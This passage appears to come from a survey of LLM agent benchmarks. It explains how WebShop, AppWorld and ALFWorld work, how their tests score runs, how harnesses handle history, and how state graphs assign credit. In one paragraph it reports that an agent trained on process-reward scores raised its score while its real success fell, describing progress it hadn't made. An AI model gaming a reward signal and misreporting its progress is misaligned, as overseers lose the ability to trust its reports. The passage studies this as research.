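| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| People (experts in WebShop, crowd workers on the live sites) | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The trained agents did about as well on Amazon as in WebShop and somewhat worse on eBay. The fixed rule succeeded twice as often on Amazon as in WebShop, and Yao and colleagues attribute this to Amazon's better search engine. They found eBay's search engine weaker because it sometimes returned no results for a long query. eBay also doesn't allow some of the products in WebShop, such as certain foods.

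Ma and colleagues repeated the Amazon test with LASER, which scored 85.4 with a success rate of 62%. These results are close to the human figures and higher than LASER's 75.6 and 50% in WebShop. They also attribute the improvement to Amazon's search engine. But part of it may come from the scoring, because a person can accept a synonym that WebShop's program would reject.

These tests are good evidence that skill at searching and choosing carries over from the simulated shop to a real one. They cover only that part of shopping, and a program simplified the pages first. The agent didn't have to log in, enter an address or pay. WebShop also gives the same credit for any price within the limit, so an agent has no reason to compare an 80-dollar pair of sneakers with a similar pair at 40. *WebMall* (2025), a later benchmark with 91 tasks across several shops, includes finding the cheapest offer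 and completing the checkout.

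## What does AppWorld ask an agent to do?

An AppWorld task is a request someone might give an assistant with access to their phone and accounts, such as to like all of today's Venmo payments that involve their roommates. The agent has to write Python code to work out which apps hold the information it needs, log in to them and make the change. Logging in and sending money are ordinary steps in AppWorld, but WebShop leaves them out.

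### The apps and their data

*ProST* lists the nine apps: Amazon for shopping, Spotify for music, Venmo for payments between people, Gmail for email, Todoist for to-do lists, SimpleNote for notes, Splitwise for shared expenses, a phone app that holds the user's contacts and messages, and a file system. The agent can call 457 APIs, including one that searches the contacts and another that likes a payment.

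AppWorld stores the data of its roughly 100 fictitious users in 101 database tables with about 370,000 rows. The records are consistent across apps, so a roommate in the user's phone contacts can also appear in the user's Venmo feed. A request may depend on information in an app that the user doesn't name. On average, a task involves 1.8 apps, 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code. These averages probably describe finished solutions and leave out the extra calls an agent makes to read documentation and correct mistakes.

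The simulation has 1,780 unit tests of its own, small programs that each check one expected behaviour. They cover 98% of its code and reduce the risk that an agent fails because of a bug in an app.

### How an agent works with the apps

The environment runs each piece of the agent's Python code and returns the printed output or an error message. Variables keep their values between turns, so the agent can save a list of contacts and use it several turns later.

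The agent can list each app's APIs and look up their documentation, so it doesn't need to know the APIs beforehand. The call `apis.api_docs.show_api_doc(app_name, api_name)` returns the inputs an API requires and the structure of its output.

The agent usually has to log in to an app to read or change a user's data. It looks up the user's password for the app, logs in and receives an access token, a string that it has to include in later calls to that app. When it has finished, it calls another API to mark the task as complete, and gives its answer there if the request was a question. It can also use this call to report that it couldn't do the task. In the single-agent experiments in *ProST*, a run failed if the agent reported this or hadn't finished after 50 turns.

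### One request from login to completion

The request about roommates doesn't name them, so the agent has to find out who they are. It can read the documentation for searching the phone contacts, log in to the phone app and retrieve everyone saved as a roommate. It then logs in to Venmo, which needs a separate password and token, and looks up how to read the social feed, a list of payments visible to the user. The feed comes in pages, so the agent has to keep requesting pages until it has all of today's payments. In simplified form, the code that makes the change could look like this:

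```python
for payment in todays_payments:
    if payment["sender"] in roommates or payment["receiver"] in roommates:
        apis.venmo.like_transaction(payment["id"], access_token=venmo_token)
```

The agent then marks the task as complete.

An agent can make mistakes in this task without getting an error message. If it reads only the first page of the feed, it may miss payments on later pages, and if it checks only the sender, it misses payments to a roommate. It won't notice either mistake unless it checks its own work.

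GPT-4o needed 18 steps in the example from Li and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent inside AppWorld and includes a successful run of the same task in 12 turns, along with two flawed runs from earlier in training. The number of turns can vary this much because one piece of code may contain a single call or a loop that makes dozens.

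### How the tests judge a run

Each task has its own handwritten unit tests, which examine the database after the agent has finished. Chen and colleagues describe three kinds. The first checks that the agent made the requested changes, the second that it made no extraneous ones, and the third that it gave the right answer if the task called for one.

The second kind is AppWorld's check for unwanted side effects. An agent that liked every payment in the feed would fail this check because, along with the right payments, it would have liked payments between other people. An agent that ordered an extra product or deleted the wrong message would also fail. The check covers only changes to the database, so it can't detect an agent reading private messages unrelated to the request.

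The tests accept any solution that leads to the right result. The agent may look up the roommates before or after reading the feed, and like the payments one by one or in a loop. A test that compared the agent's calls with a reference solution would reject many correct runs. Chen and colleagues ran their trained agent 100 times on the roommates task, and 98 runs succeeded, using 94 different sequences of API calls.

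A run counts as a success only if it passes every test. In one failed run that Chen and colleagues report, on a task about liked songs, the agent passed four of the six tests. *Explore More, Drift Less* defines two rewards that researchers can use in training, for a task with M tests:

partial reward = number of tests passed / M

full reward = 1 if the run passes all M tests, otherwise 0

The run about liked songs would earn a partial reward of 0.67 and a full reward of 0. Even a poor run can earn some partial reward, since an agent that does nothing makes no extraneous changes and passes any test that checks only for those. Chen and colleagues trained their agent on the partial reward, while *Explore More, Drift Less* mainly uses the full one. When its researchers switched to the partial reward, the success rate on one test set fell by 1.8 percentage points. They trained each version only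 once, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

Because the agent can run any code, it can break the program that is testing it. *Explore More, Drift Less* scores a run as a failure if the agent's own code loops forever or uses up the memory. If the server crashes for another reason, the researchers leave the run out of training so that the agent isn't penalized for something it didn't do.

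### Scenarios, splits and the two success rates

AppWorld has 750 tasks, three for each of 250 scenarios. The three tasks in a scenario are similar requests with different details, and they are all in the same split.

| Split | Tasks | Scenarios | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 105 | 35 | Training an agent |
| Development | 60 | 20 | Checking an agent while building it |
| Test-normal | 168 | 56 | Testing on tasks similar to the training tasks |
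| Test-challenge | 417 | 139 | Testing on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps |
| All | 750 | 250 | |

Researchers may have fewer training tasks than the table shows. *ProST* reports finding only 90 when loading the data, and *Explore More, Drift Less* also trains on 90.

Papers report two success rates. Task goal completion (TGC) is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passes all the tests. Scenario goal completion (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent passes all the tests on all three variants. Suppose the three variants are to like today's payments involving roommates, yesterday's payments involving coworkers, and this week's payments involving siblings. If the agent completes only the first two, its TGC for this scenario is 67% and its SGC is 0%. SGC therefore measures how reliably an agent handles a kind of request when the details change.

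Comparing the two rates also shows whether an agent's failures cluster in the same scenarios. In its leaderboard run on test-normal, the agent from *Explore More, Drift Less* had a TGC of 86.9% (146 of 168 tasks) and an SGC of 80.4% (45 of 56 scenarios), so its 22 failed tasks came from 11 scenarios. If it had failed each task independently with the same probability, it would have completed all three variants in about 66% of scenarios (0.869³). An agent that fails one variant is evidently more likely to fail the others, probably because they need the same APIs and similar reasoning. The test set is therefore less informative than 168 unrelated tasks would be, since the three variants of a scenario partly repeat the same problem.

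### What is new in test-challenge

Tasks in test-challenge require more API calls than those in test-normal, and each uses at least one app that doesn't appear in the training tasks. The agent can still read the new app's documentation during the run. The split therefore tests whether a trained agent has learned how to work with APIs in general or only the details of the apps it practised on.

Unfamiliar apps are only part of what makes test-challenge harder. In the results that Li and colleagues compiled, GPT-4o's TGC fell from 48.8% on test-normal to 30.2% on test-challenge, although it had not been trained on any of AppWorld's apps. Longer tasks probably account for much of that drop. Qwen2.5-32B scored 39.2% on test-normal and 21.0% on test-challenge when only prompted, and 61.5% and 36.3% after training with GRPO. These are gains of about 22 and 15 percentage points, so a good part of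 what the model learned carried over to unfamiliar apps.

Each task also has a difficulty level from 1 to 3. In test-normal, the agent that Li and colleagues trained with GRPO completed 85.3% of level 1 tasks, 67.5% of level 2 and 35.5% of level 3. In test-challenge, it completed 75.4%, 30.6% and 26.1%. The drop from test-normal to test-challenge is especially large at level 2, so tasks at the same level can differ considerably in how hard they are for an agent.

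### How agents typically fail

Many failures begin when an agent guesses something it could have looked up. Chen and colleagues found that before training, their agent often called an API without reading its documentation, made unwarranted assumptions, and invented values such as a placeholder password. It also gave up too easily after an error. All of these habits became less common during reinforcement learning. The environment rewarded the agent only for passing tests, so the agent presumably learned to look things up because it succeeded more often when it did.

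Training Qwen2.5-32B to imitate AppWorld's reference solutions, however, lowered its success rate on test-normal tasks from 39.2% with prompting alone to 6.2%, according to figures that Li and colleagues took from Chen and colleagues. This may be partly because the reference solutions contain no failed calls, so the model gets no practice in recovering from them.

Working out the steps seems to be harder for a capable model than writing the code. To collect training examples for *ProST*, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B attempt 147 training and development tasks 20 times each. It succeeded in 1,034 of the 2,940 attempts, or 35%. They repeated the 1,906 failed attempts with general instructions in plain language, and 1,396 succeeded. For the remaining 510, they provided pseudocode, an outline of the solution program, and 414 succeeded. The model could usually write working code once it was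 told what the code should do. The instructions may not account for all the added successes, because some of the attempts would have succeeded on a second try without help.

*ProST* also examines where in a task errors occur. Its system has three agents, one that plans subtasks, one that writes code for them, and one that criticises the code when it fails. With ordinary training, the small models in this system made more errors in the middle subtasks than in the first and last. The first is typically the login and the last marks the task as complete, so both vary little between tasks. The middle subtasks contain the work specific to the request. The researchers counted error messages in runs that eventually succeeded, so the result doesn't show which errors cause a run to fail.

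Failed runs also tend to be longer than successful ones. In *ProST*, they used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), probably because the agent kept trying different fixes. A long run can reach the harness's limit before the agent finds a fix that works.

Raising that limit helps an agent that already works well. *Explore More, Drift Less* trained an agent with a limit of 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens, then tested it with that limit and with a limit of 100 turns and about 61,000 tokens. The larger limit raised its average TGC from 79.5% to 83.2% on test-normal and from 54.6% to 66.1% on test-challenge. Most of the improvement was on the hardest tasks and on those with unfamiliar apps, where an agent has more to look up and more mistakes to correct. The paper raised both limits together, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent had been short of turns or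 tokens.

Even with the larger limit, the agent was inconsistent. It completed 82.5% of test-challenge tasks at least once in four runs, but only 66.1% in an average run. About half of its failed runs were on tasks it completed in another run.

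## How do fixed commands differ from open-ended text actions?

An ALFWorld agent chooses from about a dozen fixed commands and fills in object names. A WebShop agent clicks buttons and writes search queries, and an AppWorld agent can submit any Python program. The language model produces text in all three, but the environments differ in which texts they accept and how much a single action can do.

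### From a short menu to any program

Sokoban, which *GraphHCA* (2026), a paper on training agents, also uses, allows even less choice than ALFWorld. In this puzzle, the agent pushes boxes around a grid and always has the same four moves. ALFWorld has few verbs, but each can be combined with many object names. The kitchen in the cup-heating task from Li and colleagues has 33 places, so "go to" alone gives 33 commands. If the kitchen also held 30 portable objects, "take" would give 30 × 33 = 990 combinations and "put" another 990. Shridhar and colleagues found that some scenes produced thousands of such commands at a single step. Few of them work at any moment, since the agent can only take what is in front of it and put down what it is holding.

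WebShop combines a menu of buttons with free-text search queries. Because a program can list all the buttons, Yao and colleagues could run their exhaustive test of products and options, which took hundreds or thousands of steps per task. They note that a similar test of every query would be harder to design because the number of possible queries is infinite.

The free-text part of WebShop seems to be the easier part. When Yao and colleagues gave their exhaustive program different queries, its success rate varied only from 84.2% with queries from their trained model to 87.8% with a human expert's last query. In separate tests of their trained agent, using the plain instruction as the query instead of a model-written one lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points, while removing language pre-training from the model that chose the clicks cut it by nearly two-thirds. An unlimited set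 of actions need not be the main source of difficulty if many of them work about equally well.

AppWorld has a fixed set of APIs, but the agent can call them in any order, with any inputs, and inside its own loops and conditions, so no program could list all the possibilities.

### What "continuous" text means

In the SALT paper, Li and colleagues write that AppWorld's actions and observations "reside in a continuous textual space", and contrast this with the discrete actions of ALFWorld and WebShop. Strictly speaking, text is discrete too, because a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a robot's joint, can take any value within a range. The same paper defines every action as a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and its AppWorld harness limits each response to 1,500 tokens, so the number of possible actions is finite, though extremely large.

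The size of a change to a text may not match the size of its effect. In the code for liking payments that involve roommates, changing "or" to "and" would make the agent like only payments between two roommates. Renaming a variable throughout the program would not affect what the agent does.

The phrase makes more sense as a description of a practically unbounded set in which many different strings can have the same effect. These two programs, for example, both find the user's Venmo password:

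```python
for account in apis.supervisor.show_account_passwords():
    if account["account_name"] == "venmo":
        venmo_password = account["password"]
```

```python
accounts = apis.supervisor.show_account_passwords()
passwords = {a["account_name"]: a["password"] for a in accounts}
venmo_password = passwords["venmo"]
```

Both programs store the password in `venmo_password` and neither changes anything in the apps, yet they have no line in common. They are equivalent only if the user has a Venmo password. Without one, the first program would finish normally and the agent would discover the problem only when it tried to use the variable, whereas the second would stop with an error on its last line.

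For AppWorld, Wang and colleagues prompt the model to write any thoughts as comments in the code, so an action can include sentences that Python ignores. Because these comments can vary, two runs that make the same API calls in the same order will probably submit different strings.

In ALFWorld, usually only one string produces each effect. WebShop is in between because each button has one label, but the search engine ignores word order, so "red shoes" and "shoes red" return the same products. Li and colleagues could therefore compare actions directly in these two environments, but used embeddings to compare them in AppWorld.

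### How a harness changes the action space

The environment determines which actions are possible, but the harness can offer the model a much smaller choice. WebShop accepts any search query, for example, but Yao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent that only picked from ten queries written by a separate model. They kept that model's parameters fixed because they were concerned that reinforcement learning would degrade its language.

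In ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues first had agents choose from the game engine's list of valid commands. These agents quickly overfitted without learning common sense or the conditions under which a command works, and they then failed in the visual simulator. Filling in command templates produced too many candidates, so the researchers had the agent compose each command token by token. By their estimate, producing a valid ten-token command at random is as likely as guessing ten tokens in a row correctly, each from about 20,000 options.

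An agent can make some progress by choosing at random from a list of admissible actions. The random program that Lei and colleagues used to explore ALFWorld picked its commands from this list, with some verbs weighted more heavily than others. The 4,256 observations they selected included 435 of the agent cleaning something, 423 of it cooling something and 204 of it heating something. The program needed no rule that heating requires a microwave and an object in hand, because the command to heat something is on the list only when both conditions hold.

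Many current harnesses print this list in the prompt. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) does so for ALFWorld and leaves out only the "help" command. *GraphHCA* and Wang and colleagues print one for WebShop, though the model must still write the search query itself. For AppWorld, Wang and colleagues provide a worked example and the calls for looking up documentation, but no list of currently valid calls.

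### What happens when researchers remove the list

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same agents in ALFWorld with and without the list of commands. Without the list, the prompt described eleven types of command, such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", and the model had to fill in the names. Each agent attempted every task 64 times, with at most 30 steps per run.

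All the agents used Qwen2.5-7B. One had no additional training, and three others had practised predicting the observation that follows an action. The researchers rewarded one for matching the true observation, another for matching an observation from a different moment, and the third at random. This tested whether learning accurate predictions makes an agent act better. Each cell in the table gives the result with the list and then without it. A failed action is a step on which the environment carried out no command.

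| Reward in training | Successful runs | Tasks solved in at least one of 64 runs | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 11.5% → 0.02% | 56.2% → 1.1% | 63.3% → 98.4% |
| Match with true observation | 37.3% → 9.0% | 83.9% → 52.9% | 19.4% → 65.3% |
| Match with wrong observation | 34.6% → 14.5% | 83.2% → 70.8% | 14.3% → 49.6% |
| Random | 30.4% → 14.3% | 87.2% → 74.1% | 19.5% → 55.7% |

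Removing the list made every agent much worse and changed which training method did best. The agent trained on true observations had the highest success rate per run with the list, but the lowest of the three trained agents without it.

The untrained agent failed on 63% of its steps even when it could have copied a valid command from the list in its prompt. The list also seems to affect the model's reasoning, not just the commands it writes. With the list, the untrained model's reasoning mentioned a specific object or place it had already observed on 45.6% of steps, compared with 7.5% without it. Part of this difference may arise because an agent whose commands keep failing has little new to mention.

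The untrained agent's near-zero result may exaggerate the effect of removing the list. The prompt without the list gives "put" as the command for placing an object, while several other recent harnesses use "move". If the game in this experiment accepted only "move", an agent that followed the prompt exactly could never put anything down. The untrained agent's few successes fit this explanation, since they were all in "examine in light" tasks, the only type that doesn't require placing an object. If Che and colleagues used all 274 test tasks, as the percentages suggest, the agent succeeded in about three of 17,536 runs.

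An agent that failed on 98% of its steps must also have failed at moving around and picking things up, so a wrong verb for placing objects can't be the whole explanation. The trained agents completed some placing tasks without the list. They may have learned the accepted wording during training, since the prediction exercises included commands from earlier runs. None of the agents had trained on the chores themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how far a present-day agent's success rate of over 90% would fall without the list.

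Larger models can also struggle to format commands correctly. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) has no ALFWorld scores for Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 with ReAct prompting, because both models kept writing malformed commands and got stuck repeating them. Qwen3-235B completed 61% of the tasks with ReAct. With the paper's own planning method, Gemini-2.5-Flash completed 92% of the pick-and-place tasks and 90% of the cleaning tasks, so its missing ReAct scores are poor evidence about whether it could plan a chore.

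### What an error costs

An invalid ALFWorld command doesn't change the world, so the agent loses a step but can try again. In training, the agent may also lose reward. *GTR* (2025), which trains agents in the visual version, awards 50 points for completing the task and deducts 1 for each illegal action.

Failed commands can use up most of an agent's steps. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, the untrained agent without the list typically used all 30 steps in a run, but 98.4% of its commands failed, so it carried out only about one command in every two runs. It also spent 66% of its steps repeating the same cycle of observations and actions, compared with 25% when it had the list.

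Invalid clicks in WebShop are equally harmless. The costly mistake there is a valid click on "Buy", because the agent can't return the product.

In AppWorld, a program can fail after it has changed something. Suppose an agent writes a loop to send money to three roommates, and the third payment stops with an error because the address is wrong. The first two payments have gone through, and Python doesn't undo them. If the agent corrects the address and runs the whole loop again, it pays two people twice. The task's tests would then detect the extra payments, and the run would fail even though the final code contained no error.

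Some programming errors are as harmless as an invalid ALFWorld command. Python checks the syntax of a whole block before running it, so a missing bracket stops every line from running. Error messages are also usually more informative than ALFWorld's "Nothing happens", because they name the type of error and often the line. But if an error occurs while the code is running, the agent still has to work out which calls had already taken effect, and it may need to read the data again.

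In *Act More, Decide Less* (2026), the agent can write up to six ALFWorld commands in one turn. The harness checks the form of every command before carrying out any of them, and rejects the whole turn if one is invalid. This prevents a malformed command from leaving a turn half-finished, but a correctly formed command can still fail. For example, the agent may submit commands to go to a cabinet, open it and take an apple from it before knowing whether there is an apple inside.

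### How much one action can do

An ordinary ALFWorld turn contains one command. Searching fifteen closed cabinets can take thirty turns, because the agent needs one turn to reach each cabinet and another to open it. With six commands per turn, the same search would take five turns, but the agent would have to write all six commands in advance and couldn't add a condition such as "stop if you find the cup".

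A Python program can include such conditions. One AppWorld action can request page after page of the payment feed, stop when it reaches yesterday's payments, and like every matching payment. If the feed had five relevant pages and twenty matching payments, this would take 25 API calls but only one turn. But the agent usually sees the output only after the loop has finished. If the condition is wrong, the program may like twenty wrong payments before the agent can notice, whereas an agent that liked them one at a time could stop after the first.

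The number of steps is therefore a poor basis for comparing the environments. An agent with 30 turns in AppWorld may be able to do far more than one with 50 turns in ALFWorld, depending on how much it puts into each program. The harness also limits the length of each program. In AppWorld, Wang and colleagues allow 512 tokens per response, and Li and colleagues allow 1,500. An average AppWorld solution has about 50 lines, which might not fit into 512 tokens, especially with comments. An agent under the lower limit may have to split its work over more turns, even though AppWorld would accept the whole program at once.

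## What does the agent see at each step, and what stays hidden?

After each action, the agent sees a sentence or two in ALFWorld, a page of shop text in WebShop, and whatever its code prints in AppWorld. None of these observations shows the whole state, so the agent also depends on the earlier steps that the harness includes in the prompt.

### Three observations side by side

The following examples are invented but keep to the form of each environment. An ALFWorld agent walks to a countertop and reads:

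```
You arrive at countertop 1. On the countertop 1, you see a knife 1, and a mug 2.
```

A WebShop agent opens a product and reads:

```
Back to search | Prev | Size: S, M, L | Color: navy, moss green | TREKORA Mens Rain Jacket Waterproof Hooded Windbreaker Lightweight Packable Outdoor Coat Gift for Dad | Price: $46.99 | Description | Overview | Buy
```

An AppWorld agent prints one entry from the payment feed and reads:

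```
{"id": 4127, "sender": "ana@example.com", "receiver": "leo@example.com", "amount": 18.0, "note": "Pizza night", "likes": 2}
```

The ALFWorld sentence comes from a template and contains almost nothing irrelevant. The WebShop page has a fixed layout, but the seller wrote the product title, and the agent has to find the two or three words in it that matter for the request. AppWorld's output has labelled fields that code can process directly. The agent largely controls the output's length, since it can print the whole feed or only the number of payments in it.

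Wang and colleagues limit their prompts to 2,048 tokens in ALFWorld, 4,096 in WebShop and 13,000 in AppWorld, which gives a rough idea of how the observations differ in length. Each limit applies to the whole prompt, including instructions and earlier steps, so a single observation is usually much shorter. In ALFWorld, the list of admissible actions can be longer than the observation.

Training on longer and noisier observations may help agents in environments they haven't trained in. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) scored four environments on how much information the agent has to process. WebShop scored 3,063, about twice ALFWorld's 1,572. They then trained an agent in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. Agents trained in ALFWorld kept the least of their ability in the other environments. Adding a little irrelevant text to the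 observations during training made agents do better in environments they hadn't trained in. The comparison between environments is weak evidence, because there were only four and they also differed in how much planning they required. The result from adding text is stronger evidence, because nothing else about the task changed.

### What each environment hides

In ALFWorld, the agent can't see what is inside closed containers or at other locations. The text it reads when it arrives at a location also leaves out the object it is holding, and checking that object with "inventory" or "examine" takes a step.

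In WebShop, the agent sees only the page it has open. A description it hasn't opened may show whether the product has an attribute that the reward program checks. The agent can't see the program's list of attributes, whatever action it takes.

Ma and colleagues count the options the agent has selected as part of the state in WebShop, along with the page and the product. If the page text doesn't mark the selected size or colour, the agent can tell what it has selected only from a record of its clicks. A harness that drops old clicks could then leave the agent unsure whether it is ready to buy.

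AppWorld hides the most data, because the agent sees a row of the large database only after its code requests and prints it. Lists come in pages, with five entries per page by default, according to the instructions in *ACON* (2025), a method for shortening agents' histories. At that setting, an agent would need five calls to get all 23 payments in a feed. Data can also stay hidden in Python variables, for example when the agent saves a long list of contacts without printing it.

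### One observation, several states

Suppose an ALFWorld agent has to put a hot apple on a countertop. It visits countertop 1, sees a knife and a mug, and leaves. It later finds an apple in the fridge, heats it in the microwave and returns to countertop 1. The environment returns the same text on both visits, but the agent should keep searching after the first and put the apple down on the second.

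If the agent had taken the apple but not heated it, it would read the same sentence, though it should now go to the microwave. The "inventory" command would show that the agent is carrying apple 1, but not whether the apple is hot.

A list of admissible actions reveals part of the hidden state. The command to put apple 1 on countertop 1 is valid only if the agent is holding the apple, so the list differs between the first and second visits even though the observation is the same. This may be one reason agents do so much better with the list. The list doesn't show whether the apple is hot or cold, because the agent can put it down either way.

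The same problem occurs in AppWorld when code prints too little. A loop that likes matching payments and then prints "Done" produces the same output whether it liked twenty payments or none. Here the agent can avoid this by printing the number of likes.

### What the agent has to remember

*AMBER* (2026), a paper on web agents, points out that the current page doesn't show which parts of a task the agent has completed or which actions it has tried without success. The table shows how this applies to the three environments. The last column draws on the information that Ma and colleagues add to the current observation when they define a state.

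| | Missing from the current observation | How the agent can find it | What to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Contents of closed containers and other places; the object in hand | Go there and open the container; "inventory" or "examine" | What it is holding and which objects it has moved |
| WebShop | Unopened pages; the attributes that the program checks | Open the pages; nothing reveals the list of attributes | Selected options; product pages and sections it has opened |
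| AppWorld | Rows it hasn't queried; variables it hasn't printed | Make another call or print the variable | Answers to earlier queries; changes it has made |

The simplest harness puts the full history in every prompt, so the prompt gets longer and more expensive with each step. Another common choice is to include only the last few steps, as *BLPO* (2026) does for ALFWorld and WebShop. A harness can also replace older steps with a summary, or store them and select the ones that seem relevant.

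An agent that keeps only its recent steps can lose information it still needs. *ContextRender* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) describes an AppWorld run in which the agent had to settle a dinner bill among roommates. At turn 8, it looked up the contact details of Kathryn, Troy and Nancy. It used Kathryn's and Troy's email addresses at turns 15 and 16 to request payments. At turn 18 it needed Nancy's address to pay her, and that address appeared only in the output from turn 8. With limited space for history, a rule that kept the newest outputs would have dropped it. A rule that kept the outputs most similar in meaning to the current step would also have dropped it, because it would have ranked text about Venmo payments above a list of contacts.

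### Experiments with history in ALFWorld and WebShop

When Shridhar and colleagues introduced ALFWorld, they tested how their agent, BUTLER, performed with different kinds of memory. BUTLER normally read the opening description of the room and the five most recent distinct observations. It also had a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network updated at each step. Keeping the opening description helped in unseen rooms, where BUTLER wrote place names more accurately, while the recurrent memory helped particularly in seen rooms. In a separate test in the visual simulator, an agent that received no observations completed no tasks, so memorising a sequence of commands wasn't enough.

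He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with the method from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. They included either the last two or the last four steps in the prompt. The table shows the success rates with two steps and then with four.

| | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
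|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 90.2% → 93.3% | 93.3% → 95.6% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 84.8% → 91.5% | 92.2% → 95.2% |
| WebShop | 66.5% → 73.2% | 77.6% → 77.8% |

The smaller model gained more from the longer history. According to He and colleagues, it tends to take more redundant steps. That would give it more to keep track of. The larger model gained almost nothing in WebShop, perhaps because runs there are short. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, which used other models, the average run took 11 to 13 steps in WebShop and 22 to 33 in ALFWorld. The table averages results over three random seeds at test time, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would have changed them.

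An agent with a short history can keep searching the same places. In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B to choose ALFWorld commands from a lettered menu. They inspected failed runs in which the agent saw only its last two steps, and most were loops that lasted until the 50-step limit. The agent kept returning to the same three or four places and left other cabinets closed. Two steps after searching a place, it no longer had any record of the search.

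The researchers then added a memory written by an ordinary program. The program reads the game's replies and records the agent's location, what it is holding, what it has found, which places it hasn't visited and which operations it has completed. With the two-step history unchanged, the memory raised the success rate in unseen rooms from 91.8% to 97.8%, or from 123 to 131 of the 134 tasks. The difference was larger early in training. After 40 of the 150 rounds, the success rate was 52.2% without the memory and 79.9% with it.

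How the harness presents the history also seems to matter. In an earlier version of the same system, without the memory, the agent succeeded on 77.6% of tasks when the prompt included two past steps and 93.3% when it included six. The later version reached 91.8% with two steps and no memory. The researchers had changed how the prompt paired actions with observations, the menu, and part of the training method, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

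In another experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to imitate successful runs, writing its commands as free text. It completed all 134 tasks when it had both the memory and the list of admissible actions. Success was 99.3% without the list and 90.5% without the memory, so the memory mattered more for this agent. The perfect score is partly due to the harness, which kept track of the search for the agent.

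*Read More, Think More* (2026) also tests the effect of history, on other web tasks, by comparing agents that see none, four or nine of their past observations. With more history, most of the models performed better and tended to repeat their previous action less often.

### Full history, recent steps and summaries in AppWorld

Kashmira and colleagues compared ways of shortening the agent's history, using all 168 tasks in AppWorld's test-normal split. Every method except keeping the full history had to fit the earlier steps into about 6,000 tokens. Their own method, ContextRender, prioritizes outputs that are recent, relevant or contain something the agent has already reused. The paper reports most results as changes relative to ContextRender, and the table converts them into success rates for GPT-4.1.

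| Earlier steps in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full history | 77.4% |
| Outputs selected by ContextRender | 75.6% |
| History compressed with ACON | 73.2% |
| Recent outputs and a summary of older ones | 70.2% |
| Outputs most similar to the latest messages | 70.2% |
| Summary of the whole history | 67.3% |
| Most recent outputs only | 66.1% |

The agent completed 19 fewer tasks with only the most recent outputs than with the full history. To see why, the researchers checked which outputs in recorded runs a rule based on recency would have kept. The rule would have kept 95.7% of the outputs that the agent reused within three turns, but only 18.5% of those it reused after more than 25 turns.

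Across three models and both AppWorld test sets, ContextRender did better than the full history in four of six comparisons, and it cost 12% to 32% less on the tasks where it had to shorten anything. The full history may sometimes do worse because irrelevant text in a long prompt distracts the model. But some of the differences are small, and the first two rows of the table differ by only three tasks.

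*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that an AppWorld agent can often recover a lost fact by repeating a query. The researchers found that simply dropping the oldest steps remained competitive at moderate lengths. They suspected that summaries cause a different problem by making the agent lose track of what it has done and whether to stop. To test this, they took the point just before a run ended and gave the agent different versions of its history. The agent ended the run in 44.6% of samples with a summary at their 2K limit, 77.2% with the most recent steps at the same limit, and 66.6% with the full history.

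## What is a state graph, and why build one from an agent's runs?

Training methods such as GRPO have an agent attempt each task several times and record how each attempt ended, which gives researchers more information than the agent has during any one run. A state graph joins these attempts wherever they passed through the same state. Its nodes are states, and its edges are the actions that led from one state to the next. Training methods use the graph to estimate which steps helped, even though the environment reports only whether the whole run succeeded.

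### One reward for dozens of steps

GRPO calculates a single advantage for each run by subtracting the group's mean reward from the run's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then assigns that advantage to every step in the run. Suppose an ALFWorld agent finds an egg and heats it, but reaches the step limit before putting it down. GRPO then makes all of its actions less likely, including the useful ones. If the agent opens the same empty drawer twice in a successful run, GRPO makes that repetition more likely.

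Good actions occur more often in successful runs, so GRPO still works on average, but the signal for any one step is noisy. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GraphGPO, another training method, found that 65% of steps in successful runs did not meaningfully advance the task, while 22% of steps in failed runs did.

A direct way to judge a step would be to return to the state before it, try other actions and see how those runs end. For a single task with eight runs of 30 steps each, trying seven alternatives at every step after the first would take more than 1,600 extra continuations.

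Another option is a process reward model, a second model that scores each action. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, tested three such models while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld. The best one gave a success rate of 48.4%, slightly below the 50.0% of GRPO alone. In WebShop, they trained an agent on scores from a different model, Web-Shepherd. The average Web-Shepherd score rose from 0.19 to 0.91 during training, while the success rate fell from 3.9% to 0.6%. In the runs they inspected, the agent described progress it hadn't made. Their set-up may have encouraged this, because they gave Web-Shepherd the agent's earlier thoughts and actions but not the pages the agent had visited.

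A state graph needs no extra runs and no second model. In an ALFWorld experiment by Li and colleagues, computing step-level advantages from the graph added 0.15 seconds to each training step, while running the agent took 240 seconds.

### A graph from three shopping runs

Each edge in a state graph consists of a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. A matching rule determines which moments in different runs count as the same state. In the invented WebShop example below, two moments match if the agent has the same page open with the same options selected.

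The request is for a navy jacket. The agent attempts it three times, and only a perfect purchase earns a reward:

- **Run 1:** The agent searches, opens product X, selects navy and buys it. The reward is 1.
- **Run 2:** The agent makes the same search and opens X, but selects green and buys it. The reward is 0.
- **Run 3:** The agent makes the same search, opens product Y and buys it. The reward is 0.

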